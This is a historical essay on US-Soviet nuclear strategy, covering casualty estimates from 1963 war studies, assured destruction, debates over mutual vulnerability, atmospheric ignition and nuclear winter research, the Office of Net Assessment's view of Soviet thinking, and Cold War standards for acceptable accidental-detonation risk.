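In the 1963 study's scenario for a 1964 war, a Soviet first strike landed 409 weapons on the United States and killed 93 million people. If the United States struck first, only 108 Soviet weapons got through, about a quarter as many, but they still killed 63 million. The death toll stayed high because the surviving Soviet weapons were large and the Soviet Union would have aimed them at cities to do the most harm it could.

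The staff also tested whether much better defenses would help. They assumed that American missiles could destroy 98 or 99 percent of the Soviet missiles whose locations were known, that air defenses would stop 95 percent of bombs and air-launched missiles, and that the country had antimissile systems around 23 cities and blast shelters for 34 million people. Even with these advantages, the United States would have lost 51 million people in a 1968 war in which it struck first. In a separate test, attackers avoided the antimissile defenses by exploding 136 ten-megaton warheads on the ground outside the defended areas and letting fallout drift in. This would have killed 47 million people in the 23 cities. A modest program of fallout shelters would have saved about 30 million of them.

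Some of the inputs were wrong or at least doubtful. The rise in American deaths to 134 million depended partly on the assumption that 100-megaton Soviet weapons would enter service from 1965, but no evidence has emerged that the Soviet Union ever deployed one. The State Department's *A Study of US-Soviet Military Relationships 1957-1976* (1967) put American deaths from Soviet retaliation in early 1965 at 25 to 35 million. That was about half the subcommittee's figure for mid-1964, though both estimates were in the tens of millions. The study put deaths at 80 to 100 million by late 1967.

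When General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, presented the findings on 12 September 1963, Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate". The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* describes a consensus at that meeting that an American preemptive strike would be futile. Yet the United States was still ahead by the subcommittee's figures, losing fewer people than the Soviet Union in the hypothetical 1964 war even when struck first, and keeping more weapons after every exchange. The main change was in how much officials thought such a lead was worth. McNamara had reached the same view by mid-1962, when he wrote on a memorandum that a "worsened relative military position" after a nuclear war meant little to him if each side could destroy the other's civilization. In February 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that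 planners who would count 100 million dead Russians against 30 million dead Americans as a win were living in a "dreamland".

Johnson thought the stalemate made nuclear war impossible as long as rational men governed. Rusk doubted this, arguing that if each side felt sure the other would never use nuclear weapons, one of them might be tempted to push too far. The war plan still had its option for preemption.

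The 1963 report was the last annual one. In 1964 the staff examined a crisis in Western Europe and reported military worries that allied troops were badly placed to defend West Germany without nuclear weapons. This implied that McNamara's plans for non-nuclear defense would be harder and more expensive than he had suggested. Staff member James Goodby recalled in 2014 that McNamara became visibly angry at the briefing and the next day proposed abolishing the subcommittee. In his written proposal, dated 23 December 1964, McNamara cited only efficiency and duplicated work. President Lyndon Johnson agreed, and the subcommittee was gone by early 1965.

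Goodby may have placed the events closer together than they were. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1965), they met McNamara to discuss the 1964 report on 6 July, more than five months before the date on his proposal. Goodby's explanation is still plausible because the subcommittee gave officers a way to reach the White House without going through the secretary of defense.

### Assured destruction as a standard

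If being ahead no longer meant much, McNamara needed another way to decide how many weapons were enough. In 1961 he had favored counterforce, with some weapons held back to threaten cities later. By late 1963 he was stressing assured destruction. He still rejected a full first-strike capability because he considered it infeasible and likely to speed up the arms race, and he would fund only limited efforts to reduce damage to the United States.

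In a December 1964 memorandum, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, McNamara (1964) wrote of "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation". The standard had to be quantified, and early in 1965 he told Congress that destroying a quarter to a third of the population and about two-thirds of industry would be enough. By 1968 he had lowered these thresholds to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry.

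Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's systems analysis office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published the underlying arithmetic in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). They estimated the immediate damage to the Soviet Union, with a projected 1972 population of 247 million, from different numbers of one-megaton warheads:

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
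|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% |

The first 200 warheads destroy most of the industry because the Soviet Union had concentrated it in large cities. Going from 400 to 800 warheads destroys only one more percentage point of industry. McNamara could therefore tell the services that weapons beyond about 400 delivered megatons would add very little damage, whatever the size of the Soviet force. Soviet improvements still mattered if they could reduce the number of American weapons that would survive and reach their targets.

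This was a useful rule for deciding when to stop adding weapons, but its threshold was based more on the point where additional weapons would add little damage than on evidence about what would deter Soviet leaders. It is hard to find any study of those leaders that informed either version. McNamara also said that his calculation was not the actual targeting doctrine, and the generals kept planning attacks on Soviet forces.

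### A fact, a policy or a mistake?

People who argued about mutual vulnerability were often answering different questions. Some asked whether it existed, some whether the United States should preserve it, and others whether better weapons and defenses could end it.

By the late 1960s there was very strong evidence that mutual deterrence existed. "Mutual deterrence is here," a State Department study group wrote in 1967, and it expected this to last at least a decade. A general on the Soviet General Staff, quoted in *Time*, wrote that there was no practical way to repulse a nuclear missile attack and that a nuclear war would kill at least 500 to 600 million people. In a 1981 *Foreign Affairs* article, the arms control official Spurgeon Keeny and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky argued that mutual vulnerability followed from the existence of large nuclear arsenals, so no government could simply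 decide to end it.

Before the 1963 study, Albert Wohlstetter had argued that deterrence was not automatic, in the essay that became Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He called the balance "precarious" because deterrence required forces that could survive a well-planned attack, and bases close to the enemy might not. On this view, governments had to work to stay able to retaliate.

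Governments made a separate choice about whether to preserve the other side's ability to retaliate. A government that accepted mutual vulnerability as policy would limit its own missile defenses, because they might push the rival to build more missiles. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) describes a long contest between officials who wanted a clear American lead and officials who thought peace depended on both sides being equally vulnerable. The first group dominated until the early 1960s, and the second for about a decade after the Cuban missile crisis. The advocates of superiority regained influence from the mid-1970s.

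Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, shortened "mutual assured destruction" to MAD as an insult. He thought it perverse for a government to aim at leaving its own people exposed. Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued in a 1980 article, *Victory Is Possible*, that counterforce attacks combined with defenses could hold American deaths to about 20 million. They said this would make American threats more believable, including threats made on behalf of allies. The State Department group had also seen that American vulnerability was making Europeans doubt that the United States would fight a nuclear war for them, and it advised against ruling out larger defensive programs.

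The 20 million figure is hard to accept. In 1963, the subcommittee estimated 51 million even with much smaller Soviet forces and very generous assumptions about American defenses. Defenses could have saved lives, and the subcommittee thought an effective national missile defense would change the outcome more than any other single development. But nobody had a defense that worked well enough, and the attacker could respond with more warheads or with fallout. Critics of MAD fairly objected to making vulnerability a goal, but they had no way to escape it.

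### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Most of the damage estimates above assume retaliation. In 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, physicists at Berkeley considered a disaster that a single bomb might cause. Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the surrounding air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to set off others nearby, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon did the calculation and concluded that this would not happen.

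Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller version at Los Alamos in August 1946, a year after the first test. Their report, LA-602, is titled *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. A reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy, and hot electrons lose energy quickly by giving off radiation. The authors calculated a "safety factor":

Safety factor = energy lost to radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion

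A value above 1 means the reaction dies out. The authors deliberately assumed that nitrogen fused very easily, and the factor's lowest value was still about 1.6, at temperatures of around 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than a fission bomb. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters. At that size, electrons would also have passed energy to light, draining still more heat. The authors thought ignition unlikely even on these assumptions, but they called for more work because the argument was complicated and experimental data were poor. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published a more general analysis and ruled out a self-spreading nuclear explosion in the air or the oceans.

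It is less clear how much risk the wartime leaders would accept. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the early bomb research, wrote in his 1956 memoir *Atomic Quest* that nobody should build the bomb without firmly concluding that it could not explode the air or the sea. But in a 1959 article based on an interview with him, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this in 1976. He held that there had never been a probability to weigh because ignition was impossible.

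Bethe's account fits the technical record better. LA-602 compares energies and contains no probability, and a safety factor of 1.6 can't be converted into a probability of three in a million. Compton may have used the number to explain "negligible" to Buck, a novelist, or she may have misunderstood him. People have continued to cite it anyway, most recently in proposals for a "Compton constant" for AI.

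Bethe's answer leaves out the chance that the physicists were wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing to the yield. The philosopher Toby Ord uses this example in *The Precipice* (2020) to argue that the wartime calculation was not reliable enough for the stakes. The comparison is a bit unfair, since LA-602 had margins built in and Bravo's designers were trying to predict an exact yield. But if the physicists had been wrong about ignition, everyone would have died, including the people of the Soviet Union, and only a small group of American officials and scientists knew the question existed.

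### Nuclear winter

The annual damage studies had a gap, which the subcommittee partly acknowledged in 1963 when it noted that it could count only the effects of nuclear weapons that were known and could be assessed. The 1958 report projected that fires would burn 169,000 square miles of the United States, but the staff did not examine where the smoke would go. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* describes later analyses that were also narrow, covering only direct damage in wars where each side fired once.

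In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out how much smoke a nuclear war would produce. In *Nuclear Winter* (1983), Richard Turco, Owen Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan worked out how that smoke might affect the climate. Burning cities would send up black soot. Rain would wash out most of the soot below about 10 kilometers within days or weeks, but soot that reached the stratosphere, above the weather, could stay there for years because sunlight would heat it and lift it higher. It would spread around the globe and block sunlight, so land would cool quickly and crops would fail, even in countries that had taken no part in the war.

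In the first estimates, the five authors calculated that wars of several thousand megatons could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. They thought that even 100 megatons exploded over major cities could bring months of freezing weather in summer. Sagan concluded that even a country that carried out a perfect first strike and suffered no retaliation might be ruined by smoke from the cities it had burned. Scientists later called this "self-assured destruction".

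Critics quickly found weaknesses in the 1983 model, which treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no oceans to supply warmth and no winds to spread the smoke unevenly. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model, reported much milder cooling, and concluded that the worst global outcomes were very unlikely. By 1990 the original five authors had revised their estimate to an average summer cooling of 10 to 20°C over land at middle northern latitudes, still enough to destroy harvests. Teller, then at the Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a propagandist but did not deny that cooling was possible. He argued that there were too many unknowns to be sure.

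Congress asked the Pentagon for its view of nuclear winter, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger answered in March 1985 with a short report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*. He accepted that severe cooling might happen, but stressed the uncertainties and saw no reason to change policy. He thought the prospect strengthened the case for the deterrence and missile defense programs the administration already wanted.

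Most of the dispute today is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated the superpower case with two modern climate models, which Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* calls a replay of the 1983 study. They found freezing summer temperatures across much of the Northern Hemisphere, but they assumed 150 million tonnes of soot rather than calculating the amount. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos tried to model the fires from a war between India and Pakistan. In their simulation, most of the smoke stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Other scientists objected that they had based the fire on an American suburb, which has much less to burn than a dense city.

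The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, did not settle how much environmental damage a nuclear war would cause. Its committee ran no models of its own, left out radioactive fallout, and followed the chain from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society. Each step adds uncertainty. Cities have changed since the great urban fires of the past, nobody knows well how rubble burns, and rain might remove a little of the soot or a lot. The committee noted that many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than countries now have. It proposed four cases for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and recommended that federal agencies support projects to compare the models with one another.

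*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) finds broad agreement in this literature that large amounts of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet. Ross attributes much of the remaining disagreement to where scientists work. University scientists mostly expect severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from spending on nuclear weapons, mostly doubt them. This pattern doesn't show who is right about the smoke, and university scientists who want disarmament also have a stake in the answer. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to report in 2027.

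There is little sign that research on nuclear winter changed American plans or forces. According to Ross, Pentagon assessments still cover only prompt military effects such as blast and local fallout. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said in 2000 that the research had strongly motivated him to act. Soviet and American arsenals shrank after 1986, but Gorbachev also wanted to relieve a struggling economy and improve relations with the West, so it is hard to say how much the research contributed.

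## What did the Office of Net Assessment make of the nuclear competition?

The Office of Net Assessment treated the nuclear competition as a long contest that American analysts could not understand by counting weapons, because Soviet leaders might measure the same forces differently. In the mid-1970s its director, Andrew Marshall, worried that Soviet programs were weakening the American threat to retaliate. After the Cold War, former Soviet officers told researchers under contract to the office that they had spent those years fearing an American first strike. Marshall's 1973 program was about the balance, and its known list of subjects did not include accidents or other dangers both countries shared.

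### Marshall's method

Before moving to the Pentagon, Marshall led a small Net Assessment Group on the National Security Council staff. In August 1972 the group proposed comparing the efficiency and effectiveness of the American and Soviet military establishments. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected, partly because no well-understood method existed. By March 1973 Marshall was offering Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, five options, one of which was to give up. Marshall thought an interdepartmental group on how to do net assessment was "not likely to produce much of value". Three weeks later Kissinger (1973) ordered such a group in *Program for National Net Assessment* and made Marshall its chairman.

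In memoranda from that spring, which Skypek quotes at length, Marshall wrote that a net assessment should determine whether the United States has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting better or worse, and what is causing it. He wanted his staff to leave the choice of remedy to others. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that the concept was still poorly defined and that civilians should not be making military assessments.

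Eliot Cohen, who worked for Marshall in the 1980s, later divided the method into trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios. Marshall's August 1976 memorandum on the future of the strategic balance shows how the first three applied to nuclear forces. The trend was that Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate, which put American silos at growing risk. For doctrine, Marshall looked at Soviet preparations to survive a nuclear war, including shelters for leaders and civilians, grain reserves and dispersed factories. These preparations did not fit the American idea of mutual vulnerability. The asymmetry was that Moscow was protecting what American retaliation was supposed to threaten.

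The office would then use scenarios to project such trends, typically 20 to 25 years ahead. It often did this with war games, in which one team played the Soviet side, another the American side, and a third refereed. An exchange calculation ends with the number of weapons that survive a first strike, but Marshall also wanted to know whether those weapons could still destroy what Soviet leaders valued.

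Marshall's 1976 assessment was probably too gloomy. He expected the loss of American silos to reduce the threat to the Soviet economy, but about 2,500 Poseidon warheads were normally at sea. At roughly 40 kilotons each, they come to about 290 equivalent megatons, well above the 200 that the Pentagon estimated would destroy 72 percent of Soviet industry in its assured-destruction calculations. Marshall had reason to question that estimate, since dispersed factories would have reduced the damage and some warheads would have failed, but the submarines left a wide margin. The estimates of Soviet missile accuracy that worried him were also exaggerated.

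### What is public and what is secret

The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) called for a comparison of what each country spent to produce, maintain and operate similar forces. The nuclear balance was among the subjects proposed that year, but the work began with armies, and the office's major assessments of the strategic nuclear balance came in 1977–79. Barry Watts, who joined the office in 1978, told Skypek that these assessments strongly influenced senior Pentagon officials and that Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent findings from them to the White House. Watts was in a position to know, but he was describing the importance of his own office.

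Outsiders know the office's method much better than its findings. Skypek found the 1976 memorandum in an unpublished collection, and he relied on Watts's emails, not the reports themselves, for evidence of the 1977–79 assessments' influence. Schutte (2012) had access to more than 400 pages of interviews for an autobiography that Marshall abandoned, but *Casting Net Assessment*, his biography of Marshall, ends before the office opened. He credits Watts and Andrew May, another longtime associate of Marshall, with getting many of RAND's early reports declassified.

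Without the full nuclear reports, it is hard to tell which war scenarios the analysts used, what numbers they relied on or how sure they were. One early document the government has released is a memorandum from the Department of Defense (1974), in which a reader agreed with the message of a naval net assessment but called its measures "still rather crude" and easy to attack. The nuclear work a few years later may have been much better, though this is a guess.

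### How the Soviets judged the balance

Marshall corrected the usual comparisons mainly by asking how the Soviets themselves judged the balance. In a 1982 article he warned that Soviet analysts probably assumed different scenarios and objectives, did different calculations and used different measures of effectiveness. These differences matter because deterrence depends on what the other side believes. If Washington calculates that 200 American missiles would survive a Soviet attack but Moscow calculates that 20 would, Moscow will use its own figure in deciding whether to attack.

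The idea went back to RAND. In the early missile age the Soviet Union built fewer intercontinental weapons than Americans expected and put more into shorter-range ones, which American estimators found hard to explain. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) describes how James Schlesinger, then at RAND and later secretary of defense, traced this to the German invasion of 1941, which he thought had left Soviet planners preoccupied with another attack from Western Europe, this time with American help. Marshall and his colleague Joseph Loftus, who had studied long-term trends in Soviet military spending, influenced Schlesinger's view that history also shaped how Soviet organizations behaved.

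Fritz Ermarth, an intelligence analyst who had also worked at RAND, published a comparison of American and Soviet strategic thought in 1978. He was among the many American experts who believed that Soviet leaders did not want a nuclear war but would try to win one if it came. Until the Soviet Union began to collapse, these experts relied mostly on Soviet writings and weapons as evidence.

In the early 1990s the Office of Net Assessment paid for a more direct test. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, compared American Cold War assessments with what former Soviet officials said in interviews. John Hines, a former Army officer and Soviet specialist, had conducted the interviews, and he also used them in a doctoral thesis. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, includes interview records for 22 people on the Soviet side and seven American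 officials, one of them Marshall. These are some of the main Soviet witnesses:

| Witness | Position | What he told Hines |
|---|---|---|
| Sergei Akhromeev | Chief of the General Staff, 1984–88 | The Soviet Union had accepted nuclear deterrence by the late 1960s |
| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | Moscow sought superiority, as he believed Washington did |
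| Vitalii Tsygichko | Modeler of nuclear and conventional war for military intelligence | Political leaders set out to get ahead once they reached parity in the early 1970s |
| Vitalii Kataev | Senior adviser on defense industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee | Accuracy and other improvements tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s |
| Varfolomei Korobushin | First deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | He firmly believed that the United States was willing and able to strike first |

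Soviet analysts judged "nuclear power" by yield, number of weapons and accuracy, giving accuracy the most weight. In the late 1970s, an American counting launchers would have seen a Soviet lead, while a Soviet analyst looking at accuracy could see that lead disappearing. According to Hines, the Soviets thought the balance was unstable because new technology could quickly upset it, and they felt secure only with a clear lead. They never accepted mutual vulnerability as a goal, although they understood that each side could devastate the other.

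Nearly all the Soviet witnesses said they had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. They cited its accurate multiple-warhead missiles, its refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons first, and the Pershing II missiles it put in Europe in the 1980s. They also pointed to American missile silos, which were weaker than Soviet ones and fairly close together. The Soviets reasoned that a country expecting to retaliate would have protected its missiles better, so these must be first-strike weapons. People in Washington saw the same weak silos as evidence that the United States was in danger, and called the problem the "window of vulnerability".

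American analysts could misread Soviet protective measures in much the same way. Marshall and others saw leadership shelters as a sign that Moscow was serious about fighting a nuclear war. Hines concludes from the interviews that the shelters reflected Soviet doubt that striking first would prevent an American attack. Danilevich described a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, heard that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of industry. Asked to press a button that would launch a practice retaliation, Brezhnev turned pale and repeatedly asked the defense minister whether it was really an exercise. Danilevich said that political leaders did not take part in another nuclear exercise during the Cold War.

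The interviews also cast doubt on using weapons trends to infer Soviet intentions. American analysts generally assumed that Soviet generals ordered the missiles they needed. In Hines's account, the defense industries had more power than the generals and kept factories running whether or not the forces wanted the product. One officer complained that the country had 12 types of ICBM because competing designers all got their way. The size of the arsenal could therefore reflect factory politics more than plans for war. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that Marshall was not entirely satisfied with the study and not persuaded by its argument about industry. His skepticism is a little surprising, since he had long argued that organizations shaped Soviet forces.

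Hines argues that some American officials who wanted the United States to prepare to fight a nuclear war made the subtler mistake of attributing their own preferred strategy to Moscow. A senior American strategist admitted to Hines that he and others had been more eager to portray the Soviets this way because they were frustrated with colleagues who thought only about deterrence. Trying to assess the balance as the Soviets saw it does not prevent this mistake if analysts substitute their own views for Soviet ones.

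The testimony also has weaknesses. The witnesses were speaking years later, often about decisions that reflected on them, and Hines could not get into the relevant archives for the period after 1963. Kataev insisted that the American MX missile dated from the mid-1960s, several years before the program began. Retired Soviet generals also had an interest in describing their plans as defensive. Still, they admitted to seeking superiority, even though this made their plans look less defensive, and lectures from the General Staff's academy in the 1970s largely support their account of doctrine. The evidence that they feared an American first strike is strong, though it does not show that every Soviet leader expected one.

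### Accidents and command failure

Skypek writes that net assessors view relations between states as competitive by nature. This view makes it easy to record a Soviet lead in missile payload or an American lead in submarines, but harder to include a false alarm that might kill tens of millions of people in both countries, because neither side gains an advantage from it.

Marshall's four questions were broad enough to cover such a danger. But Skypek lists the subjects proposed in 1973 as the nuclear and conventional balances, research costs, doctrine, weapons programs, defense economics and energy. The program's membership had a similar slant. In June 1973 Kissinger issued *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*, which created a standing committee with members from the State Department, the Pentagon and the office of the director of central intelligence, under a chairman from the National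 Security Council staff. Neither the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the weapons laboratories, nor the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had a seat, although the State Department could have spoken for the latter. That November the secretary of defense took over responsibility for starting assessments, which moved the work further from both agencies.

Much of the work on safety was done outside the Office of Net Assessment. The weapons laboratories studied the warheads, the military commands wrote the rules for handling them and investigated accidents, and the arms control agency worked on agreements with Moscow. These bodies had the necessary expertise, so dividing the work this way made sense for most purposes, though it could hide trade-offs like the one in advance authorization.

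Command and control, the system that warns leaders of an attack and carries orders to their forces, fell on both sides of this divide. In 1975 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, completed a long secret history of American command, control and warning. It supported a wider history of the arms competition that Schlesinger had ordered as defense secretary, so the Pentagon's analysts did study the subject alongside the rivalry, at least as history.

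The interviews that Marshall's office later funded show why the balance also had to include command and control. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the missile forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The missile forces' own institute put the figure at 10 percent. For a force of 1,400 missiles, those estimates mean 28 or 140 launches. Podvig estimated that about 300 Soviet missiles would have survived in their silos in 1979. The estimates may not describe the same year or attack, but surviving missiles can't be launched if the order doesn't reach them.

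Hines also asked about launches without a proper order. Akhromeev told him that the General Staff set out in the early 1970s to prevent unauthorized use and was confident of its central control by the middle of the decade. According to Danilevich, it then worked to ensure that an order to retaliate would get through. The Office of Net Assessment thus sponsored a study that covered the balance, command failure and unauthorized use together, but it came out in 1995, four years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

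The documents show that shared dangers such as accidents were not a stated part of the program when it began. Marshall's staff may have studied them later. A list of proposed subjects from 1973 is weak evidence about what a secretive office did over the next 18 years, and a study of Soviet command failures would have been among the last things it released.

### Pressure and false alarms

A net assessment can identify what a rival fears, and a government can use that knowledge to pressure the rival. For example, supporters of the American bomber force argued that new bombers would push Soviet leaders, who remembered the German invasion of 1941, to keep spending heavily on air defenses instead of on weapons that threatened the United States. This was different from trying to bankrupt the Soviet Union, which Marshall told Hines had never been American policy. He said the Joint Chiefs had worried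 that Moscow could always outspend Washington.

Presidential Directive 59, which President Carter signed in July 1980, applied pressure more directly. It called for the ability to target Soviet political and military leaders and gave the president more options for limited strikes. By Marshall's account, he and the Pentagon official Walter Slocombe had run a related review of targeting, and during it intelligence analysts found extensive shelters for the Soviet leadership. The directive was meant to convince those leaders that they would not escape a nuclear war, and Brown personally approved articles intended to tell them so. Marshall had wanted to keep diagnosis separate from recommendation, but here he was involved in both.

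Soviet officials received the message but understood it differently, as a plan for a surprise attack that would kill their leaders before they could respond. A government that fears such an attack has a reason to act quickly on any warning. Korobushin said that Soviet satellites could detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, and that radar could confirm the attack with about 14 minutes left. An order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, so leaders had a little over 10 minutes to find out whether the warning was false and decide what to do.

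Iurii Mozzhorin, who directed the main Soviet missile research institute, had raised this problem in 1966. Some officers opposed spending on stronger silos because they planned to launch before American missiles landed. Mozzhorin asked whether anyone could decide in ten minutes, on the word of a duty officer watching a radar screen, to take millions of lives. Stronger silos would let leaders wait, while more accurate American weapons gave them more reason to launch early. An American gain in the balance could therefore make a mistaken Soviet launch against the United States more likely.

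American war plans kept the option of preemption, and Burr and Savranskaya note that Soviet generals had wanted the same option because they feared an American first strike. Each side watched for signs that the other was preparing to attack, so a false warning could have started a nuclear war.

Directive 59 and Marshall's office did not cause all of this. In 1969, Soviet leaders approved launching under attack in principle, and the technology for it was ready in 1979, a year before Carter signed the directive. Watts also thought the office's assessments had the least influence under Caspar Weinberger, who ran the Pentagon from 1981 to 1987, when Soviet fears of an American attack were especially high.

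Defenders of the pressure can also reply that the two countries took safety measures while it continued. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war in 1971 and agreed to improve the hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1984, and both kept building weapons in the meantime. Fear may also have made Soviet leaders more careful. Brezhnev's behavior in 1972 suggests that he would have needed a great deal of convincing to launch a real attack.

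Some of the Soviet response may even have made it easier for leaders to wait before launching. According to Kataev and Korobushin, engineers built a system called Dead Hand that could order surviving missiles to launch if sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Leaders would have to activate it in a crisis, but they could then hold their fire on an uncertain warning, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was normally switched off.

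Other witnesses contradicted them. Viktor Surikov, who said he had helped design the automatic trigger, told Hines that the military had rejected it, and Danilevich said that the Soviets had stopped developing it because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Hines thought that the special missiles for sending launch orders had very probably entered service by the late 1970s, but was unsure whether the trigger had. Moscow never announced Dead Hand during the Cold War. If it did work, American planners who hoped to deter Soviet leaders by threatening to kill them would not have known that carrying out the threat could automatically launch Soviet missiles.

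## How was the risk of accidental or unauthorized use estimated and reduced?

American officials set a maximum acceptable probability for an accidental nuclear explosion, and engineers then tried to show, part by part, that each weapon stayed below it. The engineers could not measure the risk directly, because no nuclear explosion had ever happened by accident or without orders, and none has since. The risk was reduced with locks, rules about who could be near a weapon, and electrical parts that fail harmlessly. The armed services often resisted these measures, because anything that prevents an accidental explosion might also stop the weapon from working in a war.

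### An accident that had never happened

In many early American bombs, crews kept the nuclear core outside the weapon until shortly before they meant to use it. With the core out, a crash could set off the bomb's conventional explosives without causing a nuclear explosion. Accidents were common. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, counts five accidents in 1950 and more than 30 accidents and lesser incidents from 1951 to 1960. In the late 1950s the weapons laboratories, including Sandia, where Weaver later worked, moved to "sealed-pit" weapons with the nuclear material permanently inside. These were faster to use, but crews could no longer make them safe by removing the core.

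Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, wrote a memorandum on the risk of accidental or unauthorized use in October 1958. In *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, Wellerstein (2018) describes it as a key document in the history of nuclear safety. Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons and making more use of environmental sensors, which keep a weapon from firing until they detect the conditions of an authorized use. In a later article, reposted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, he recalled that a single airman might have had access to a weapon and could have set it off alone. He also wrote that American weapons had no locks until 1957, which is puzzling because he was still proposing locks in October 1958.

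RAND's *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage* examines what might follow if an enemy set off one weapon and made it look like an American accident.

The lack of any accidental nuclear explosion was weak evidence of safety. *Accidental War* (Goldstein and Miller, 1962) described one camp that trusted the services' "fail safe" techniques and another that pointed to 50 known weapon failures, none of which had caused a nuclear explosion. If each failure had carried a 6 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 1 in 20 chance that none occurred. The record therefore gave reasonable confidence only that the risk was below roughly 6 percent per failure. Showing with the same confidence that it was below one in a million would take about three million failures without a nuclear explosion. The 6 percent figure also assumes that all 50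 failures could have caused a nuclear explosion. Some could not have, because early weapons had removable cores and no nuclear explosion was possible without them.

### How much risk was acceptable?

Designers still needed a target for the acceptable risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. In 1955 the Army's Office of Special Weapons Developments studied the major American disasters of the previous 50 years. It calculated the size of nuclear explosion that would have killed as many people or destroyed as much property as each disaster, and plotted how often disasters of each size happened. The country had survived these disasters, so the Army inferred that the country could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate.

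No public copy of the Army study seems to exist, but its figures appear in the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957). People often call this the Sandia report, though military staff at Sandia Base in New Mexico wrote it, not the Sandia Corporation. The first two columns below follow the peacetime rates in Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. The other columns assume that accidents happen independently at a steady rate, and that the wartime rate was exactly ten times the peacetime one.

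| Yield | One accidental explosion every | Chance of at least one in ten years | Chance at the wartime rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 100,000 years | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1–10 megatons | 20,000 years | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 3,300 years | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10–100 kilotons | 500 years | 2% | 18% |
| 1–10 kilotons | 125 years | 8% | 55% |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 20 years | 39% | 99% |

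Taken together, the peacetime rates allow an accidental nuclear explosion about every 17 years, usually of less than a kiloton.

The staff at Sandia Base converted the rates into a limit for each weapon:

Limit per weapon = acceptable explosions per year × years in the stockpile ÷ number of weapons

For 1,000 weapons of 1 to 10 megatons, each kept for ten years, the limit per weapon would be 0.00005 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 2 million. The staff made this calculation for an assumed stockpile and recommended a design goal of less than 1 in 10 million per weapon over its life, from all causes. If meeting that goal made a weapon militarily unusable, they would accept looser limits while it was ready for use, such as when loaded on an aircraft. These limits were 1 in 50,000 for yields above 10 kilotons and 1 in 10,000 for yields below that. Their commander published the report only to stimulate ideas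 and did not endorse its conclusions.

One study of safety requirements for nuclear weapons guessed that human error would cause about ten times as many nuclear accidents as component failure. Several of the requirements it surveyed were "exclusive of human error", partly because designers could not control what handlers did. A weapon could therefore meet its requirement even though the requirement left out the most likely cause of an accident.

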